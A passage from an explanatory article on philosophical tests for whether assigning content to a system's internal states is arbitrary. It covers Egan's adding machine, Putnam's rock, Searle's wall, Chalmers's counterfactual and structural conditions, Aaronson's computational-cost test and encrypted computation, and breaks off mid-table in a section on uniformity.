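# Arbitrariness tests for assigning content to internal representations

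## What is an arbitrary assignment of content?

An arbitrariness test is a criterion for judging whether an assignment of content to a system's internal states rests on facts about that system, or only on the ingenuity of the person who made it. Neuroscientists hold that certain firing patterns in a rat's brain stand for places. Computer engineers hold that a certain voltage stands for the digit 1, and researchers who study language models make similar claims about patterns of activity inside them. Each claim pairs a physical state with what it is supposed to be about, and such pairings are easy to invent. Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists have proposed criteria, under several names, for sorting good pairings from bad ones. "Arbitrariness test" is a general label for these criteria, not a term from any one author.

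Philosophers call a physical or computational state that represents something a *vehicle*, and what it represents its *content*, which may be an object, a property, a quantity or a state of affairs. In his encyclopedia entry *Mental Representation*, Martínez (2025) explains that the word "vehicle" is neutral, so a researcher can use it to talk about a neuron's firing without deciding what the firing represents, or whether it represents anything. He also distinguishes the question of why some states are representations at all, when river pebbles are not, from the question of why a given representation has the content it has. An example of the second question is why the rat's "place cells" should stand for places and not for days of the week. Arbitrariness tests bear mainly on this second question.

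### An adding machine

The philosopher Frances Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, uses an adding machine to show how vehicle and content are related. By her definition, a physical system computes addition if and only if its types of physical state can be mapped to numbers so that the numbers for the causing states add up to the number for the state they cause. If one state is mapped to 2 and another to 3, then putting the machine into both must cause it to enter the state mapped to 5.

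Egan splits this mapping into two steps. A realization function, *f*<sub>R</sub>, picks out the vehicles among the physical states, and an interpretation function, *f*<sub>I</sub>, assigns each vehicle a number. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, describes vehicles as the result of grouping physical states into a more abstract causal structure. For example, 4.9 volts and 5.1 volts can count as one vehicle if the rest of the circuit responds to both in the same way. Someone who wants a particular result could cheat at either step by choosing an odd grouping or an odd interpretation.

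The choices are easy to count in a smaller machine. It has three dials, each with stops at north, east, south and west. An operator turns the first two clockwise from north, and gears turn the third by the total of both turns. If the operator turns the first dial to east and the second to south, the third turns to west. If we read north as 0, east as 1, south as 2 and west as 3, the machine has added 1 and 2 to get 3. Larger sums wrap round, as hours do on a clock, so 3 plus 2 gives 1. But the positions count as numbers only under an interpretation, and the gears would turn the same way if nobody had ever read them as arithmetic.

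An assignment of content is a mapping *f*: *S* → *C* from a set *S* of states to a set *C* of contents. With four states and four contents, each state can be assigned any of the four contents, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible mappings. If no two states may share a content, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. For ten states and ten contents, the totals are ten billion and 3,628,800. *C* can also vary, since the same states could be mapped to cities or to musical notes. Egan writes in *How to Think about Mental Content* that "mappings are cheap", and proponents of triviality arguments go further, concluding that nearly every system satisfies an account of computation or representation that requires only a mapping.

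Only two of the 24 one-to-one mappings meet Egan's condition on adding and so make the dial machine an adder. One is the clockwise reading, and the other runs anticlockwise, with north as 0, west as 1, south as 2 and east as 3. Under the remaining 22, the machine computes some other function of two numbers. If states may share a content, two more mappings out of the 256 meet the condition. One sends north and south to 0 and east and west to 2. The other sends every position to 0, so that each run of the machine comes out as 0 + 0 = 0. That last mapping meets the definition but is worthless, which is an early sign that a purely formal condition will not be enough.

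### Three senses of "arbitrary"

People call an assignment arbitrary for quite different reasons, and only one of them is a complaint that the tests can uphold.

An assignment can be *conventional*. The word "dog" does not resemble dogs, and English speakers could have settled on another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the examples of "%" and red octagonal stop signs, which get their meanings from collective arrangements. A manufacturer who engraved numerals on the dials would be making the same sort of arrangement. Being conventional does not make an assignment defective. Once speakers have a convention, they apply it to every case alike, and someone who calls a fox a dog has made a mistake. The contents of brain states are harder to explain because nobody assigned them in this way. The theories that the encyclopedia surveys assume that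 thoughts have their contents without any such arrangement, so their proponents must explain where the contents come from. Orlandi, who reviewed Egan's work for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science (BSPS), raises a related doubt about the adder. An object's mass bears no meaningful relationship to the number seven in "seven grams", so one may wonder whether a bare mapping from states to numbers should be called content.

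An assignment can also be *gerrymandered*, a term borrowed from electoral districts that politicians draw to secure a result. A gerrymandered mapping follows no rule except that its assignments yield the wanted result. Suppose someone notes the position of the third dial each evening, looks up the day's close of the Dow Jones index, and writes the pairs into a table. When a position recurs with a different closing value, she adds a clause saying that north means one value on Monday and another on Thursday. Each such clause is an *ad hoc exception*, an addition whose only justification is the case it fits. Her finished table is accurate for every close she has recorded but doesn't help her predict Friday's. Egan uses the same index to argue that a content assignment needs empirical support. States of a system could represent share prices only if they followed the market, and barring a miracle,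 that requires a causal connection between the two.

Finally, an assignment can be *underdetermined*, when several equally good rules remain. The clockwise and anticlockwise readings of the dials both follow a simple rule and get every sum right, and nothing in the gears favours either. The standard biological case is a frog that shoots out its tongue at small dark things that move. Its visual state could stand for a fly, for frog food, or for a small dark moving thing, and philosophers have defended all three. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give an example from neuroscience. Certain cells in the primary visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Such a cell could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects, or a bit of visual texture. If reliable correlation is the only requirement, it represents all three at once.

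Arbitrariness tests are meant to rule out gerrymandered mappings, not conventions. They cannot resolve underdetermination, because a criterion that rejects assignments without a rule cannot choose between two rules that meet it equally well. In the dials example, the condition on sums eliminates 22 of the 24 one-to-one readings but cannot decide between the remaining two. Some philosophers let something other than the system settle such cases. Egan, for example, treats content as a gloss that theorists choose to suit their explanatory purposes. The boundary of gerrymandering is also not perfectly sharp, since a mapping with one odd clause among a thousand regular ones still follows a rule nearly everywhere.

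### Why error must be possible

Suppose a tooth on one of the gears wears down, so that east and south now turn the third dial to south instead of west. On the clockwise reading, the machine has added 1 and 2 and got 2, which is wrong. Someone could remove the error without touching the gears by amending the mapping, so that south on the third dial means 3 when the inputs were east and south, and 2 otherwise. They could do the same for any later error, and even for a machine whose third dial spun at random. A mapping that someone adjusts until every state comes out correct therefore explains nothing about the machine. The correct sums come from the person who wrote the mapping, who had to know them beforehand. Under the original reading, the error is a fact about the mechanism and gives a mechanic a reason to inspect that tooth.

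For this reason most theories of representation must allow for *misrepresentation*, in which a vehicle has a content that does not fit the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts thoughts with natural signs. Smoke in a forest means fire, in the natural sense, only if there is a fire, so the sign cannot be false, whereas someone can think there is a fire when there isn't one. Egan quotes the philosopher Fred Dretske, who holds that a system's power to get things right amounts to something like meaning only if the system can also get things wrong.

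A theory of content can unintentionally make error impossible. Martínez describes a toy theory, which nobody holds, on which a representation means whatever causes it. A red wall causes a certain visual state, and so does a white wall under a hidden red lamp. The theory therefore gives the state the content "red, or white and lit by a red lamp", which is true on both occasions. Likewise, a state that dogs usually cause, and foxes sometimes cause in poor light, means "dog or fox". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. It resembles the repair to the worn machine, since in both cases every would-be mistake becomes part of the content. Egan connects the problem to determinacy, since no occurrence of a state can count as inaccurate unless the state has a definite condition of accuracy.

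Measuring how much information a state carries does not show whether the state misrepresents anything. Baker and colleagues describe a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the incoming image and then reaches left for an object on the right. Her visual states depend on the scene as reliably as anyone's, so they carry the same amount of information. We can say that they misrepresent the object's position only if we use a mapping from visual states to positions that was in place before she put the glasses on.

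Mistakes can also arise at more than one point. On Egan's account, a device that malfunctions, like the machine with the worn tooth, misrepresents the value of the function it computes. A visual mechanism that is working properly can also make a mistake in dim light. It computes its usual function, but a shadow has produced the state that normally goes with the edge of an object. In both cases, assigning content sorts runs of a causal process into accurate ones and mistakes, as Egan (2026) describes it in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*.

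Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, applies the requirement to language models. She proposes three criteria for saying that a component represents a property of the input: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the component can in principle misrepresent the property. In one of her invented examples, BERT, an early language model, wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation can be true only if some internal state can have the content "verb" when the word is a noun. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses the misrepresentation criterion for a network whose behaviour a simpler circuit matches closely but not perfectly, as addition matches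 the behaviour of the worn dials.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation out of the criteria for recognising a representation, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure. By contrast, half of Shea's account of how representational explanation works is that misrepresentation explains failure. The two accounts differ on what should qualify a state as a representation. This difference does not help the admirer of the worn machine, because no slip of the gears could ever count against his reading.

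### Activations and directions

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units, often called neurons. For each input, every unit computes a number, its *activation*, from the numbers in earlier layers. The activations of a layer with *d* units form a vector, a list of *d* numbers that one can picture as a point in a *d*-dimensional *activation space*. A *direction* is an arrow in that space, and any vector extends some distance along it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) give the classic example in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*: in some models, the step from the vector for "king" to the vector for "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", so a single direction seems to stand for the change from male to female. The pattern does not always hold. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75 per cent of such analogies in one test and fewer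 than 30 per cent in a larger one.

Single units are awkward vehicles because many of them respond strongly to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often look to directions, and sometimes to other shapes. Lee and colleagues, for example, cite work that found the days of the week laid out in a circle. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay for researchers who study the insides of models, traces how the meaning of the word "feature" shifts between the direction inside the network (the vehicle) and the property in the world (the content).

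The worries about the dials apply here on a larger scale, because activations vary continuously and there are infinitely many possible mappings. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may not be its only representation of refusal. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a mapping between internal states and some external state of affairs does not establish that the model represents that state of affairs.

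Philosophers and scientists have proposed five kinds of test for whether an assignment of content is more than a bare mapping: uniformity across cases, simplicity and naturalness, matching structure, use by the system itself, and behaviour under intervention.

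## Can any system be mapped onto any computation?

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam presented as a theorem the claim that every ordinary physical object, even a rock, runs every program of a certain simple kind. If he was right, claims about content are weakened along with claims about computation. The claim that a dial position stands for 3 because of its role in adding depends on the claim that the machine adds, which tells us little if a rock adds too. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* makes the same connection for brains and artificial networks: looser limits on which mappings count as implementing a computation allow more claims about representation.

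Putnam was arguing against *functionalism*, the view that a state is a pain or a belief because of its causal role, meaning its relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states, whatever material plays that role. Many cognitive scientists add that these relations are computational. Putnam had helped found functionalism in the 1960s, but he had become a critic by the time he wrote the argument, which is in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*.

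### Putnam's rock

A *finite-state automaton* is an abstract machine with a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state. Some also take inputs and give outputs, but Putnam starts with one that does neither. It has two states, A and B, and its table sends A to B and B to A. If it starts in A, its first seven states are ABABABA.

Putnam doesn't explicitly define what it means for a rock to run this automaton. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the definition that Putnam seems to rely on. It requires a mapping *f* from the rock's physical states to the automaton's states. Whenever the rock is in a physical state *p* during the chosen period, this must cause it to enter a state *q* such that the automaton's table leads from *f*(*p*) to *f*(*q*). Egan's condition on the adding machine has the same form.

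Putnam considers a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock's *maximal state* is its complete state at one instant, down to the last particle. Putnam assumes that no maximal state recurs, because light and gravity from natural clocks reach every ordinary object and keep changing it. Chalmers suspects that such signals might sometimes cancel out, but he grants the assumption.

Putnam next divides the seven minutes into one-minute intervals. He defines *s*<sub>1</sub> as the set of maximal states that the rock passes through from 12:00 until just before 12:01, *s*<sub>2</sub> as the set for the following minute, and so on up to *s*<sub>7</sub>. So far these sets only describe the rock's history, and they do not overlap because no maximal state recurs.

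He then groups the slices by disjunction, joining them with "or". The rock is in state *a* whenever it is in *s*<sub>1</sub> or *s*<sub>3</sub> or *s*<sub>5</sub> or *s*<sub>7</sub>, and in state *b* whenever it is in *s*<sub>2</sub> or *s*<sub>4</sub> or *s*<sub>6</sub>. Finally, he maps *a* to A and *b* to B. Over the seven minutes the rock goes through *abababa*, which maps to ABABABA.

Grouping the same slices differently gives a different program. The table below adds an automaton that cycles through three states and one that goes from A to B to C and then stays in C.

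| From | Slice | Alternating automaton | Three-state cycle | Automaton that stays in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | *s*<sub>1</sub> | A | A | A |
| 12:01 | *s*<sub>2</sub> | B | B | B |
| 12:02 | *s*<sub>3</sub> | A | C | C |
| 12:03 | *s*<sub>4</sub> | B | A | C |
| 12:04 | *s*<sub>5</sub> | A | B | C |
| 12:05 | *s*<sub>6</sub> | B | C | C |
| 12:06 | *s*<sub>7</sub> | A | A | C |

The labels in each column come from the automaton's rules, and the rock supplies only seven distinct slices. Anything with enough distinguishable states would work just as well. Newman's objection in the philosophy of science is a similar point about structure.

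Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, points out that legitimate physical states can be disjunctive, so *a* and *b* can't be dismissed as unreal just because each lumps together slices with nothing in common. A rock can have the same net electric charge in countless microscopic arrangements, and a computer can hold the same value as signals in quite different components. Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would rule out *a* and *b*. He also rejects the complaint that Putnam's states change over time, because Putnam uses the clock only to pick out which maximal states he means, and the set then stays fixed.

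### Searle's wall

John Searle reached a similar conclusion in 1990 with a simpler argument. He argued that the wall behind his desk contains so many moving molecules that some pattern of their movements is bound to have the same structure as Wordstar, an early word processor. If a matching pattern is enough to run a program, then the wall is running Wordstar. Sprevak puts the number of atoms in a typical wall above 10<sup>25</sup>. He also notes two possible objections. Searle assumes that the pattern exists without producing it, and his argument seems to need a large object. Putnam avoids both objections because he constructs the pattern, even for small objects.

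Searle concluded that computation is *observer-relative*, meaning that an object's physical properties don't make it a computer unless someone interprets it as one. Putnam concluded that if having a mind were a matter of running the right automaton, as functionalism holds, rocks would have minds.

He admitted that automata with inputs and outputs are harder to find in a rock, since a rock lacks the right inputs and outputs. For these automata he made the narrower claim that any system that responds to inputs in the right way runs every automaton that responds in that way, whatever happens inside. Functionalism would then collapse into behaviourism, the view that to have a mind is only to have certain dispositions to behave, although functionalists had always claimed to offer more than that.

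The problem also matters outside the philosophy of mind. If a laptop implements every sorting procedure at once, no one can explain why it sorts slowly by saying that it uses a slow procedure. Searle's way out is to say that computations exist only relative to somebody's interests and interpretations. Sprevak explains that this creates a problem for cognitive scientists who want to explain minds in terms of computations in the brain, because their explanation would already assume a mind.

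### Counterfactuals

Chalmers agrees that Putnam's labels fit the rock's actual history, but objects that they don't cover what the rock would have done in other circumstances. He holds that a real implementation must support such *counterfactuals*. If the computation goes from state A to state B, then whenever the system is in a state that maps to A, it must go on to one that maps to B, however it got there.

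The rock fails this requirement even for the steps it actually went through. In Sprevak's examples, one more photon might have struck it, or it might have been a trillionth of a degree warmer. Its maximal states would then have been different, and Putnam's list does not cover them. Putnam did argue that the rock's being in *a* determines that it will next be in *b*. He said that a being with unlimited mathematical ability could work out the next state from the present one, given the laws of nature and the conditions at the rock's boundary from then on. Chalmers objects to including the boundary conditions. If the calculation may use everything that will strike the rock during the next minute, it does not show that the present state brings about the next one.

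The rock also lacks counterparts to the states that the automaton has but did not visit. Suppose the table contains three further rules, from C to D, from D to E and from E back to C. A run that starts in A never uses these rules, but a machine that implements the automaton must still be able to follow them. Putnam's mapping assigns nothing to C, D or E. It matches a *trace*, the series of states in one run, and many different automata share that trace. Chalmers remarks that a videotape of someone's life also goes through the right series of states, yet no one thinks the tape has a mind.

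Putnam objected to one appeal to counterfactuals because they depend on judgments about which possible worlds are most like ours, and such judgments are vaguer than the notion they are meant to explain. Chalmers answers that he requires only that the transition be lawful, which doesn't involve ranking worlds. Two masses, for example, attract each other under any circumstances, not just between 12:00 and 12:07 today.

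But these demands turn out to be easy to meet, as Chalmers himself goes on to show. Suppose that the rock contains a *clock*, a part that reliably runs through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a *dial*, a part that stays in whichever of its many positions someone sets it to. Sprevak suggests dropping in a wristwatch. Write [3, 1] for the state in which the clock is at its third tick and the dial at position 1. For the automaton with five states, the mapping runs as follows:

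- With the dial at 1, the states [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1], [4, 1] and so on map to A, B, A, B and so on.
- With the dial at 2, the states [1, 2], [2, 2], [3, 2], [4, 2] and so on map to C, D, E, C and so on.

Every state of the automaton now has physical states that map to it, and every transition is as reliable as the watch. If the dial had been at 2, the system would have gone from C to D. The same method works for any automaton without inputs, although Chalmers lets the clock run forever to avoid a problem at the final tick. A rock with a watch in it therefore implements every such automaton, including the transitions it would have made from other states.

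Chalmers takes this to show how little structure such automata have. Without inputs, each state has exactly one successor, so a run follows a single path until it enters a loop. Human minds don't work like that, since what a person does next depends on what happens to them.

### Inputs and a record of them

An automaton with inputs can branch, because its next state depends on both its present state and the input. Putnam's trick could be extended by mapping inputs and outputs as freely as internal states. Sprevak shows that this would make implementation trivial again, because a thin shell around the rock is itself an open system whose states can serve as inputs and outputs. To avoid this, inputs and outputs must be of the right physical kind, such as key presses and printed text for a word processor, which a wall does not have.

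A clock and a dial are no longer enough either, because a clock runs the same way whatever the input. Chalmers finds that the clock can be replaced with an *input memory*, a part that goes into a different state for every possible series of inputs, as a tape recorder does. Any system that has a dial and an input memory, and that gives the right outputs for all inputs, implements every automaton with those inputs and outputs.

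For example, suppose an automaton has two states, Even and Odd, that track whether it has received an even or an odd number of 1s, and it prints 0 at every step. A second device does no counting. It prints 0 whatever the input and writes each input on a tape. We can map the blank tape to Even, the tape "1" to Odd, "1 0" to Odd, "1 0 1" to Even, and so on for every possible tape. Whatever is on the tape and whatever input arrives next, the device passes into a state with the correct label, so it satisfies every counterfactual in the automaton's table.

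In Chalmers's own example, one machine prints 0 for every input, while another does a long calculation to check whether the input is prime and then prints 0 either way. If the first machine has a dial and an input memory added, it implements the second under the definition. Chalmers finds this result quite counterintuitive but sees no way to avoid it for automata of this kind. Under a functionalism built from such automata, two people who behave alike would have the same mental states as long as each carried a video camera and a dial.

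Some philosophers do not see this as a problem. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that any system with the same inputs and outputs as a human brain has the same cognitive properties, however it works inside. He uses the example of Blockhead, an imaginary person whose brain has been replaced by a computer with a vast set of spreadsheets. The computer finds the current state of the sense organs in one column, reads the right bodily response from the next, then turns to the sheet named in the third. A philosopher who accepts that Blockhead thinks can also accept much of Putnam's narrower claim. But Pelczar's view does not help determine which internal state represents what, because it treats a system's internal workings as irrelevant to cognition.

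### Separate parts

Chalmers answers with the *combinatorial state automaton*, whose state is a list of components, [*S*<sup>1</sup>, *S*<sup>2</sup>, ..., *S*<sup>*n*</sup>]. A rule for each component determines its next value from the whole list and any inputs. He uses this structure because the states of brains and computers have parts that affect one another, whereas the states of an ordinary finite automaton are unstructured. To implement a combinatorial state automaton, a physical system must have a separate region for each component, and every combination of values in those regions must lead to the next combination that the rules specify.

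Suppose an automaton has a left cell and a right cell, each of which holds 0 or 1. At every step, the left cell takes the right cell's old value, and the right cell becomes 1 if the two old values differed and 0 if they were the same. The automaton goes from [0, 1] to [1, 1], then to [1, 0], then back to [0, 1]. If it starts at [0, 0], it stays there. If we ignore the cells and treat the four combinations as unstructured states, we have a loop of three states and a fourth state that leads back to itself. The rock with a watch can easily implement this unstructured version, with one dial position for the loop and another for the repeating state.

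The trick fails with two cells. If the watch is the left cell and the dial is the right cell, turning the dial should change what the watch does next, because the left cell's next value has to be the right cell's present value. But the dial doesn't affect the watch, and relabelling the watch's ticks can't make up for that. Swapping the two doesn't help, because the watch doesn't move the dial.

Adding an input memory to each region fails for a similar reason, since a region that records only its own past cannot respond to the states of the others. Every region would have to record the state of all the regions at every step. Chalmers calculates that with three regions, each record would triple in length at every step and be about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times its original length after a hundred steps. With *n* regions, each record would become *n* times as long at every step. An automaton with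 enough components to be a candidate for a mind would outgrow the known universe in a fraction of a second of the brain's time.

The vectors and regions are therefore a serious test of a mapping. Chalmers concludes that Searle's wall almost certainly fails it, because the wall's molecules do not depend on one another in the ways that the parts of Wordstar do. He concedes that one physical system implements many automata. Every system implements the one-state automaton, and a computer can run several programs at once. An observer can choose which of these descriptions to use, but that choice does not affect whether a description is true of the system.

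### The triviality that remains

Chalmers acknowledges that his universe-sized recorders, which are impossible in practice but logically possible, implement the automaton by his definition. He thinks they should not count, and he suggests two remedies without developing either. One is a "uniformity" clause, which would require a single causal mechanism behind each transition of the automaton instead of a long list of unrelated ones. The other would require the states to play a causal part in what the system does.

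The demand for separate regions is also hard to state correctly. It seems to exclude computers with virtual memory, which move a value from place to place and keep a pointer to its current location, so that no fixed region holds it. But Chalmers shows that if any physical difference can count as a component, every system that implements the unstructured version of an automaton also implements the structured version, so the watch counterexample returns. The demand that all combinations work can also be too strict. Brains change with age, and we would hardly require a part in its youthful state to work properly with parts in the states of old age.

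Some critics reject the appeal to counterfactuals. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) gives up Putnam's claim about whole automata and defends a weaker one, that every open system implements an automaton's trace over a finite time. The weaker claim is a problem only if a trace might be enough for a mind, and Chalmers acknowledges an argument by Tim Maudlin that supports this possibility. Suppose that someone blocks a connection in a part of the brain that is currently idle. The brain can no longer do certain things that it could have done, but it is odd to think that this would change what its owner is now experiencing. The appeal to counterfactuals is easier to defend for questions about content, because misrepresentation already requires that a mapping extend to cases other than the one at hand.

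In *Online Papers*, Godfrey-Smith describes a dilemma he examined in a 2009 article: a functional description of the mind either applies trivially to any complex system or only describes behaviour. He thinks functionalists can escape it by revising the popular idea that functional description is autonomous, meaning that one can say what a system does without considering its physical make-up. This is a real concession, because if only some groupings of physical states may count as one functional state, functionalists have to examine the physics to find out which.

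Sprevak argues that Chalmers's account still does not block the triviality arguments. He also doubts Chalmers's claim that it covers every kind of computation. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a control unit that moves along a tape of symbols. In Chalmers's translation, the state of the control unit and the symbols on the tape become entries in one long list. The list does not distinguish the machine's instructions from its data, although engineers build the two from different parts. It also omits the fact that a Turing machine has to pass over every square on the way to square 15,000. One could mark these differences in the list by hand, but other kinds of computer and most models in cognitive science would need different and incompatible marks. If Sprevak is right, the structure that a mapping has to preserve varies with the kind of computation, and no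 single formalism can specify it in advance.

The worry has also returned in machine learning. A 2025 theorem shows that, under broad conditions, any neural network can be mapped onto any algorithm if the mapping is unrestricted.

### Labels chosen after the fact

Another group of replies limits which mappings count. In the same volume of the journal *Synthese* as Chalmers's article, the philosopher Jack Copeland restated Searle's claim as a theorem: for any object with enough distinguishable parts, and any specification of a machine and its program, the parts can be labelled so that the object fits the specification. Copeland accepted the theorem but denied that Searle's conclusion follows from it. He classed the labelled wall with structures, familiar to logicians, that satisfy a set of axioms without being what the axioms were meant to describe.

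Copeland agreed with Chalmers that an object counts as computing only if the labelling supports counterfactuals, but he also required that the labelling not be made up after the fact. The three automata in the table above show what this second requirement excludes. To label slice *s*<sub>7</sub> of the rock with C, a person must first use the automaton's rules to work out its seventh state. Someone reading a pocket calculator, by contrast, already knows the shapes of the ten digits and can use them to read the answer to any sum, including one she does not know.

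The objection to a mapping made "after the fact" is that it depends on a computation done elsewhere, regardless of when the mapping was written down. A watch is so predictable that someone could write out all the labels for its ticks before it starts, but she would still have to run the automaton on paper to write them.

A related reply accepts that every object fits every automaton under some labelling, but denies that this matters. In an example from the logician Gottlob Frege, a pile of playing cards is fifty-two if we are counting cards and one if we are counting packs. No one concludes that counting is trivial, because we decide what to count first. Similarly, once we fix a labelling, claims about what a system computes can be false. This is fair, but we still need a reason to choose one labelling over another.

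*Semantic accounts* of computation try to settle that choice with content. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Theory of Mind*, they individuate a system's computational states by what those states represent, so only systems that manipulate representations can compute. This rules out rocks and buckets of water. However, under these accounts, we can't find out what a system represents by first finding out what it computes.

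### Does the mapping do the computing?

In a 2011 essay, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson turned the complaint about labels into a question about computational resources. Suppose someone claims that a waterfall plays chess. To use it, we would have to encode a chess position as a state of the falling water, wait, and then decode the splashes into a move. Aaronson conjectures that access to the waterfall would not make it any easier to write a good chess program, because any program that consulted the waterfall could be replaced by one that played equally well, with about the same time and memory, without consulting it. If so, the encoding and decoding perform all of the chess computation.

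Let *E* be the amount of computation needed to encode a question into the system's states, *D* the amount needed to decode the answer, and *C* the least amount needed to find the answer without the system. The system contributes something only if *E* + *D* is well below *C*.

A person can multiply two numbers of up to ten digits each on a pocket calculator if she knows which ten shapes stand for the digits. The calculator does the multiplying. To use a rock instead, she needs a decoder that maps each pair of numbers and state of the rock to a product. The rock's state has no regular connection with the product, so the decoder has to be a lookup table with a row for every pair. That is 10<sup>20</sup> rows, which would take about three million years to write at a million rows a second. Once she has the table, she can look up the product of any two numbers without the rock, so the rock does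 none of the computing.

The same test rules out the device that prints 0 and keeps a tape. To find out whether a tape maps to Even or Odd, someone must count the 1s on it, which is the task the device was supposed to have performed. The test also rules out the clock and dial, because whoever labels the ticks has to run the automaton. Chalmers's demand for counterfactuals ruled out none of these, provided that the automaton had no separate components.

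The cost test is less informative for small tasks. The machine with three dials in the previous section can receive only 16 pairs of inputs, so a full table of its answers has 16 rows, while the clockwise reading needs only the four dial positions. That difference is too small to be strong evidence. Computer scientists usually ask how the time and memory needed grow as problems get larger, but a single small machine has no larger problems to compare. One solution is to limit what a decoder may do. For example, a decoder that may only replace one symbol at a time by a fixed rule cannot count the 1s on a tape, so if the answer includes that count, the system must have done the counting.

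The *robust mapping account*, which Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini set out in a 2024 book, requires, among other things, that a system's physical states carry neither more nor less information about the course of the computation than the corresponding computational states. If they carried less, the mapping would have to supply the rest. The ban on carrying more rules out some cases that a bare mapping allows. For example, the tape that maps to the automaton's state Odd holds every input the automaton received, but the state Odd doesn't record which inputs those were. Likewise, the slice *s*<sub>5</sub> of the rock's history identifies the fifth step of the run, while the state A could belong to the first, third, fifth or seventh.

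### Encrypted computation

The mappings that have failed so far have required a lot of computation to use. Encryption separates the computation needed to use a mapping from the computation needed to find it, a distinction missing from the rock and waterfall examples.

Some ciphers let a machine calculate with numbers it cannot decrypt. In a toy version of the widely used RSA cipher, we encrypt a number by raising it to the third power and keeping the remainder after division by 33. The number 2 becomes 8, and 4 becomes 31, since 64 leaves a remainder of 31. We send 8 and 31 to a machine that multiplies them and keeps the remainder after division by 33, and it returns 17. To decrypt, we raise 17 to the seventh power and take the remainder, which is 8, the product of 2 and 4. The exponent 7 is the secret key. It is easy to work out when the divisor is 33, but real systems use divisors of around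 600 digits, and no one knows a practical way to find the key with an ordinary computer.

RSA in this form handles only multiplication. In 2009 Craig Gentry described the first scheme for *fully homomorphic encryption*, which lets a machine carry out any computation on encrypted data and return an encrypted answer. The time needed to decrypt the answer does not grow with the length of the computation, so for a long enough computation *E* + *D* is far below *C* for someone who has the key. By Aaronson's comparison, the machine has done the computation and the mapping is a good one.

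To someone without the key, the same machine looks like the waterfall. Its states resemble random noise, and trying keys, the obvious way to find a decoder, would take longer than the universe has existed. If the owner then destroys the key, nothing in the machine changes. A test based on facts about the system should therefore give the same result as before, so it must measure how much computation it takes to run the best possible decoder, whether or not anyone can find it.

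However, a decoding can be easy to compute and still be arbitrary. In the cipher known as the *one-time pad*, the key is a string of 0s and 1s as long as the message, and a 1 in the key means "change this digit". Suppose noise from a rock gives us the digits 0110. The key 1101 turns them into 1011, and other keys would turn them into any other four digits we liked. Decoding takes four trivial steps, but as with Putnam's labelling, we learn nothing from the rock, because whoever chose the key had to know the answer already.

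The good key differs from the bad one in how long it is relative to how much it decodes. An RSA key of about 600 digits decrypts every product the machine will ever compute, and there are far too many products for the key to contain them all. The key for the rock is as long as the answer it yields, and the next answer needs a new key. A decoder should therefore take little computation to use, be too short to contain the answers, and be fixed before the run.

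Shannon information does not measure how hard a mapping is to find. An encrypted number and the public part of an RSA key together carry full information about the original number, even though no one can extract it in practice. A criterion based on Shannon information would therefore count encrypted computation as genuine, and the ease of decoding with the key also suggests that it is. In an unfamiliar brain or network, a simple and accurate mapping may exist that no feasible search would find, so a researcher's failure to find one is weak evidence that there is none.

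## Does the mapping hold across cases without ad hoc exceptions?

A pocket calculator's mapping has more *uniformity* than the mapping for Putnam's rock, because it assigns contents by the same rule in every case. Someone who knows the ten digit shapes can read any sum off the calculator, but someone labeling the slices of the rock must go back to the automaton's rules for every new slice. To test a mapping for uniformity, we choose some cases and fix a rule that assigns contents to the vehicles in them. We then apply the rule, unchanged, to cases we didn't use to choose it, and count the changes it would need for every assignment to be true. We have to fix the rule before looking at the new cases, because someone who has already seen all the cases can always write a rule that needs no changes.

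### A counter with three faults

Suppose a device counts the items on a tray. It has 100 internal states, and state *n* occurs when *n* items are present, with three exceptions because someone crossed three wires during assembly. State 17 occurs when there are 46 items, state 46 when there are 82, and state 82 when there are 17.

Under the plain rule, state *n* means that *n* items are present, which is correct for 97 of the 100 states. The patched rule is correct for all 100 because it adds three exceptions: state 17 means 46 items, state 46 means 82, and state 82 means 17.

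Amending the plain rule can replace errors with exceptions, but it cannot bring their total below three. In each of the three faulty states, the number that the plain rule assigns differs from the number of items actually present, so an amended mapping cannot match both. It must either depart from the plain rule, which is an exception, or give the wrong number, which is an error.

One reason to accept errors rather than patch the rule is that patching every error would eliminate misrepresentation. A single patch doesn't go that far. It removed the error caused by the dial machine's worn tooth, but if dust gets in and state 60 occurs with 61 items, the patched rule still yields an error. Someone who kept adding a clause for every error would end up with the rule "each state means however many items are there", under which no state could be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological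 Theories of Mental Content* gives a similar case as a possible exception to the general rule that representations can misrepresent. Its example is a representation with the content "something or nothing", which is always true because it rules nothing out.

The other reason is that the patches do not help with new cases. Suppose a researcher has tested only states 1 to 60, found the faults at 17 and 46, and added a clause for each. Neither clause covers state 82, so if her patched rule gives any answer there, it gives the plain rule's wrong answer of 82 items. She would do worse still if she applied all three patches to a second counter from the same factory, in which the assembler had crossed three different wires.

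| | Plain rule | Patched rule |
|---|---|---|
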